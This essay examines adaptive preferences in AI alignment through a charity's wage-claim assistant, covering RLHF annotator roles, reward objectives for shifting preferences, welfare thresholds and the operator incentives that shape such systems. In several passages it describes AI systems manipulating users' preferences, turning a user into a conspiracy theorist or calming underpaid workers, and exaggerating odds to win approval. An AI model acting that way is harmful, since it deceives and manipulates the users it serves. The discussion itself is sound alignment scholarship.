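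This response makes most sense as a view about respect. To defend it as a way of making people better off, we would need a reason to think that what they choose is good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems has not supplied one. Researchers often justify these systems on the grounds that they estimate users' preferences and so recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this justification lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and they think the field relies on economic theories that behavioural research and philosophy have since undermined.

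Developers also don't take users at their word as much as the phrase "human feedback" suggests. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not what they would want for themselves. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes OpenAI's researchers saying in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences". When choosing annotators, those researchers tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. So a company that refuses to overrule users because it would be paternalistic has often already decided what counts as a helpful answer.

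### Which of her preferences?

A worker may also want different things at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to a worker who is resigned now but would want her wages back if she saw a colleague win a claim.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Likely result for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant gains by keeping her easy to satisfy |
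| Initial reward | Hers at the start | She gets budgeting tips even after she changes her mind |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, looking back on everything | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each moment without the assistant | Budgeting tips, if she would have stayed resigned |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how her preferences develop | The assistant can't tell her anything that would raise her hopes |
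| Myopic reward | Hers about the next step only | Budgeting tips every time she asks |
| Privileged reward | Hers in whichever state the designers consider correct | It depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Hers in every state she could reach | Often nothing at all |

The final-reward objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people. With the rewards from Bob's example, a system would turn him into a conspiracy theorist even if it planned only one step ahead, because the converted Bob would score that step 100, while the original Bob would score inaction 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

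Designers could avoid this by treating one set of preferences as authoritative, but that can backfire too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted only on his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an assistant that acted only on the preferences the worker has when she is more hopeful might push her to continue with a claim she had come to dread.

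ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it chooses one that cannot be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob hates the conspiracy theories.

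For the wage assistant, the result depends on whether a resigned worker minds hearing about a claim. Suppose silence about the claim is worth 0 to her whether she is resigned or hopeful, and a brief mention would be worth 5 if she were hopeful. If the mention would slightly annoy her when resigned, making it worth −1, ParetoUD forbids it. If she would be indifferent to it when resigned, making it worth 0, ParetoUD forbids silence, because the mention is better under her hopeful preferences and no worse under her resigned ones. The charity could find out which is true by asking resigned workers whether a brief mention bothers them.

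Comparing everything with inaction still favours whatever would have happened anyway, which for this worker means more years of low pay. *Constructive Alignment* has the same problem. It would limit how far and how fast a system can move someone's preferences from a baseline, such as what they would have been under minimal intervention. Suppose the charity measures her preferences by how often she picks the guide to claiming, and that without the assistant she would pick it 27% of the time. Raising her rate to 73% and lowering a hopeful worker's from 73% to 27% are both shifts of 46 points, so a limit of 20 points would stop both. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that a system may then have to intervene to preserve someone's agency.

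The other four constraints in *Constructive Alignment* do not depend on that baseline. A system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and it should act in ways they will endorse in hindsight. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Endorsement in hindsight is a weak test of adaptation. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, ends up content and would endorse what happened. The constraint on beliefs might rule out the assistant's behavior if it had misled her about her health.

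### Showing the missing option

The aim of keeping people's options open suggests a modest response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that a good assistant helps someone facing a hard choice to make it with better information, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. When the worker asks about rent, the charity's assistant would answer her, then add that her pay appears to be below the legal minimum and that a caseworker can file a claim for free.

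In training, the charity could similarly include a lawyer's guide among the answers that workers compare, let them read about how claims work, ask them to choose again, and train on the second choice. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss the related method of asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this better than ordinary feedback but only a partial solution, because people's existing assumptions still affect their answers.

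If the suspicion is false, mentioning a claim usually takes only a few seconds of the worker's time. The harm is much greater if her employer can read her phone and might sack her for looking into a claim, so the charity should first check that the conversation is private. An assistant that brought up the claim every evening would be treating each refusal as a mistake. It could wait until something changed, such as a new law or a colleague's successful claim, before raising it again.

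If the suspicion is correct, mentioning the claims procedure once may not be enough. Lena, for example, filed a claim only after a colleague won. An accurate account of how similar workers got their money back might work better than describing the procedure again. But some workers will still not want the money after hearing all of this, and giving them more information is unlikely to help.

### Correcting the ratings

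If the worker's standard has fallen, the charity can adjust her star ratings with anchoring vignettes, without questioning which answer she prefers. If the suspicion is false and the vignettes are sound, the adjustment should change her ratings little. If the vignettes are poor, the charity could mark down a good answer.

Correcting for a change in ranking is harder to justify. In the original wage example, 70% of the raters had adapted, and the reward model ranked budgeting tips first. For the guide to win more than half of the weighted comparisons, an adapted worker's choice would have to count for less than 3/7 (about 43%) as much as anyone else's. If the charity is right about these workers, the assistant will start explaining how to get their money. If they were really choosing budgeting tips because they needed something that worked by Friday, the charity will have cut the weight of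 their choices by more than half because they were poor.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the opposite weighting, in which developers could give more influence to people who are worse off or whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. This would help the poorer students in the Pell Grant example, who still wanted the information. But it would push the wage assistant further towards budgeting tips if the poorest workers had adapted the most. The charity would have to know whether the workers had adapted before it could know which way to adjust the weights.

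A system could also train on an estimate of what people would want if they knew more or thought about it longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this could work when preferences change through learning, but that it doesn't address the harder question of what to do when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment. Such a preference need not depend on a missing fact, since someone like Lena may know exactly how much her employer owes her.

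### What the rater was there to do

Whether the charity wrongs a worker by discounting her rating depends on why it asked for the rating. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

An annotator may apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to review. In that case, the designers can overrule the annotator freely. For example, if the charity pays people to check that answers follow its guidelines, and one of them approves an answer that omits something the guidelines require, the charity can correct the mistake.

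An annotator may instead provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Before discounting a rating, the designers then need a reason to believe it is poor evidence on the question they asked. A worker's thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer has the law right, but good evidence that she found it clear. It is also good evidence of what workers want now, even if they have adapted. Adaptation is a reason to discount the rating only when the charity uses the rating to estimate how well off an answer leaves her, or what she would want in better conditions.

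Annotators may also have authority, meaning that their decision, like a vote, gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority, but a random or representative group might if the designers have agreed to respect its decisions. Discounting members of such a group because their preferences had adapted would be like taking the vote away from citizens who expect little from the government.

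Coyne recommends separating the questions and using a suitable method for each. For example, the charity could have lawyers check legal accuracy, workers judge clarity, and a representative panel of workers decide whether the assistant should raise wage claims unprompted. Coyne also warns against what might be called "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents a decision as the annotators' but keeps control of it. The charity would be doing this if it removed the ratings of workers it considered resigned and then advertised that workers had shaped the assistant.

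Coyne is mainly concerned with people whose judgements shape a model for everyone. A worker deciding whether to pursue her own wages is in a different position because, as Enoch puts it in another context, she has a claim to the last word on her own affairs. The charity could leave her ratings out of the training data, so that the assistant doesn't learn to give everyone budgeting tips, and still give her those tips whenever she asks. The charity needs much less certainty about her to exclude her ratings than to refuse her request.

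### Setting a minimum

A reward model puts everything on a single scale, so a pleasant tone can make up for a missing legal right. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to representing a person's well-being this way. Following Sen and Nussbaum, they hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, which they represent as separate thresholds. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly proposes that, for whole economies, gains elsewhere cannot compensate for falling below a critical threshold. Ruan proposes this partly because AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

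For the wage assistant, the charity could require any advice to someone whose pay appears to be illegally low to mention that fact. Suppose the reward model gives budgeting tips a score of 2, and the same tips with a note about the claim a score of 1.5. The assistant would still have to give the second answer to every such worker, so the charity wouldn't need to decide who had adapted.

If the worker has adapted, the minimum ensures that she keeps hearing about the claim, though it can't make her want the money. If she hasn't, she has to read a sentence she didn't need. The burden would be much greater if the charity turned the opportunity into an obligation, for example by withholding budgeting tips until she filed. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) illustrates the difference with the familiar contrast between someone who fasts and someone who starves. By this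 reasoning, the charity should make sure that the worker can claim and then leave the choice to her.

Ratti and Graves would also check whether the guide makes her able to claim. They call the things that turn a resource into a real opportunity "conversion factors". She may have trouble reading legal language, her workplace may punish people who complain, or the nearest office may be three hours away. An assistant could mention her rights every time and still leave her unable to use them. London and Heidari add that removing a disadvantage counts as assistance only if it helps the person pursue plans that matter to her. Otherwise the helper risks paternalism or domination.

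The minimum is also hard to set. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear, and Barnes's worry about question-begging lists applies here too. The wage example is relatively easy because the law sets a figure. If the law allowed the employer to pay so little, the charity would have to defend its own view of what the worker was owed.

Kazeev and Phan try to avoid that dispute with a different kind of minimum. They want AI systems to be as competent as possible within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that users' approval could not override. They see some people's tolerance of corruption as a rational adaptation to exploitative institutions, and argue that a system trained on it would help sustain those institutions. They anticipate the objection that these limits reflect Western values, and reply that each can be checked against facts, such as whether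 a statement is true or whether the authorities apply a rule predictably.

In the wage example, honesty would help most, because their definition of it forbids a system to leave things out strategically to win approval. Competence would help less, because they would judge advice by its results but let the user's goal determine which results count. A resigned worker's goal may be to get through the month, and budgeting tips could achieve that. An adapted preference can therefore still affect how the advice is judged by shaping the user's goal.

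Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in judging advice by results, which they call the paternalism loophole. If the charity rewarded its assistant for every pound that workers recovered, the assistant might learn to exaggerate their chances of winning, because confident people are less likely to give up. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such exaggeration however much money it recovered, so they treat honesty as a constraint rather than weighing it against good outcomes.

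Some of their own evidence shows how easily people who want to override preferences can misread them. To show that popular preferences conflict with the rule of law, they cite a finding that 68% of Europeans think bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone could believe this and still detest bribery. Even people who have paid a bribe may have had no other way to see a doctor, and treating the bribe as evidence that they prefer bribery would be the mistake Khader calls psychologizing the structural.

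### Agreeing on a standard for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target altogether. They think an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Preferences would still provide information about people's values and about how to help a particular user. The charity's assistant might have the duties of a good human adviser, such as answering the question, pointing out any major right the client seems to have overlooked, keeping what she says confidential and letting her decide.

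In training, people or other AI models would judge answers against these duties, much as constitutional AI already uses written principles. Every worker would get the same treatment, as with a minimum, so mistakenly suspecting adaptation would do no harm. But agreed standards could require more than a minimum, including patience with someone who can't yet decide. A worker who has adapted would benefit only as much as the standards provide, and that depends on who negotiated them.

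An employer who underpays people has an interest in what the assistant tells its workers, and so has a claim to take part in negotiating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an agreement that is fair, perhaps because everyone bargains from a fair starting position or because nobody could reasonably reject the reasons behind it. An employer could hardly object reasonably to workers learning what the law says. A bigger problem may be that workers who have come to expect little may not ask for much. Kazeev and Phan raise the related objection that people with harmful values may negotiate an agreement that supports those values.

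Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards those people would hypothetically have agreed to. This requires guessing what the resigned workers would have demanded had they not become resigned, and that guess is as uncertain as a diagnosis of adaptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that each side could run its own assistant where this would do little harm to others, but that is a poor solution here because an employer's assistant could discourage claims at the workers' expense.

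### Asking the workers together

Khader's approach is to work with the people whose preferences are in question to determine what flourishing would mean. The charity could pay a group of workers to discuss what its assistant should do, including some who had won claims, some who had lost and some who had decided not to file. It could then turn their conclusions into written principles. This resembles collective constitutional AI, which Coyne describes as having a representative body choose the principles in place of the developers.

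If many of the workers have adapted, meeting people who got their money back may help them more than any phone message. If they have not, they can explain their reasons. The charity might learn that they understand wage claims but are afraid of losing their jobs, and pay for a lawyer who handles unfair dismissal. In either case, it gets better information than ratings could provide, without having to decide beforehand who has adapted.

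The difficulties are mostly practical. Someone with two jobs may not be able to attend, and the most resigned people may see no point in coming. Whoever runs the meetings can steer them, perhaps without meaning to. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* also warned that some communities consider it a violation to debate certain values at all. The charity would also have to be willing to lose the argument. If the workers had a trustworthy caseworker available, discussed the matter thoroughly and still preferred budgeting tips, the charity would have little reason under Khader's definition to keep calling their preference adaptive.

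### The power to overrule people

The charity wants the workers to get their money, but other operators may not. A company that sells a similar assistant to employers as a wellness benefit could decide that angry workers have unhealthy expectations, discount their complaints and train the assistant to calm them down. A video service could likewise claim that users who ask for fewer notifications have adapted to loneliness. Carroll and colleagues warn that strong economic incentives, often at odds with users' well-being, will shape real systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear a "tyranny of creator values", and note that even developers with a social mission have to raise money.

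These companies could also profit from accepting users' reports that they are satisfied, since an employer benefits when workers don't complain. Forbidding all outside judgement would therefore protect some users but leave others in the circumstances they have adapted to. Several proposals instead try to limit how companies use such judgements.

The first option is to guide users only with their consent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. Users who only want a system to follow instructions could have one that does. The paper's contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products would do the guiding. Requiring consent protects users well when the system's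 suspicion is wrong, but a resigned worker is unlikely to ask for help with a goal she has given up. Consent can also conflict with later wishes. If Alice asks for a burger after all, her assistant has to choose between that request and the goal she authorised it to support.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of their minimum standards, with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. They would also test whether a system still meets the standards when it adapts to different groups. People who expect little are unlikely to challenge the standards themselves, so this safeguard would depend on unions, journalists and charities doing so for them. Publication would at least make it harder for the wellness company to hide a rule against its assistant discussing pay.

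Laukkonen and colleagues also propose having many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution's idea of a good life governs everyone. This would help users who can switch assistants, though they may choose whichever one flatters them most. It would do little for a worker who can use only the assistant her employer supplies.

Coyne's distinctions suggest that, as a further safeguard, companies should be honest about whose judgement they are using. A company that overrules users on its own authority remains responsible for the result and can't blame the annotators. Coyne grants that companies have some right to decide how their products behave, particularly in matters of style, but thinks decisions with a large effect on the public are more legitimate when a representative body makes them.

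Regulators could also limit what an organization may do when it suspects adaptation. They might allow it to add accurate information, but never to withhold something a user asked for. The charity could then mention the wage claim to a worker who wanted budgeting tips, while the wellness company could not refuse to explain wage claims to a worker who asked. The company might still bury the explanation under cheerful advice about stress, so someone outside it would need to read what the workers received.
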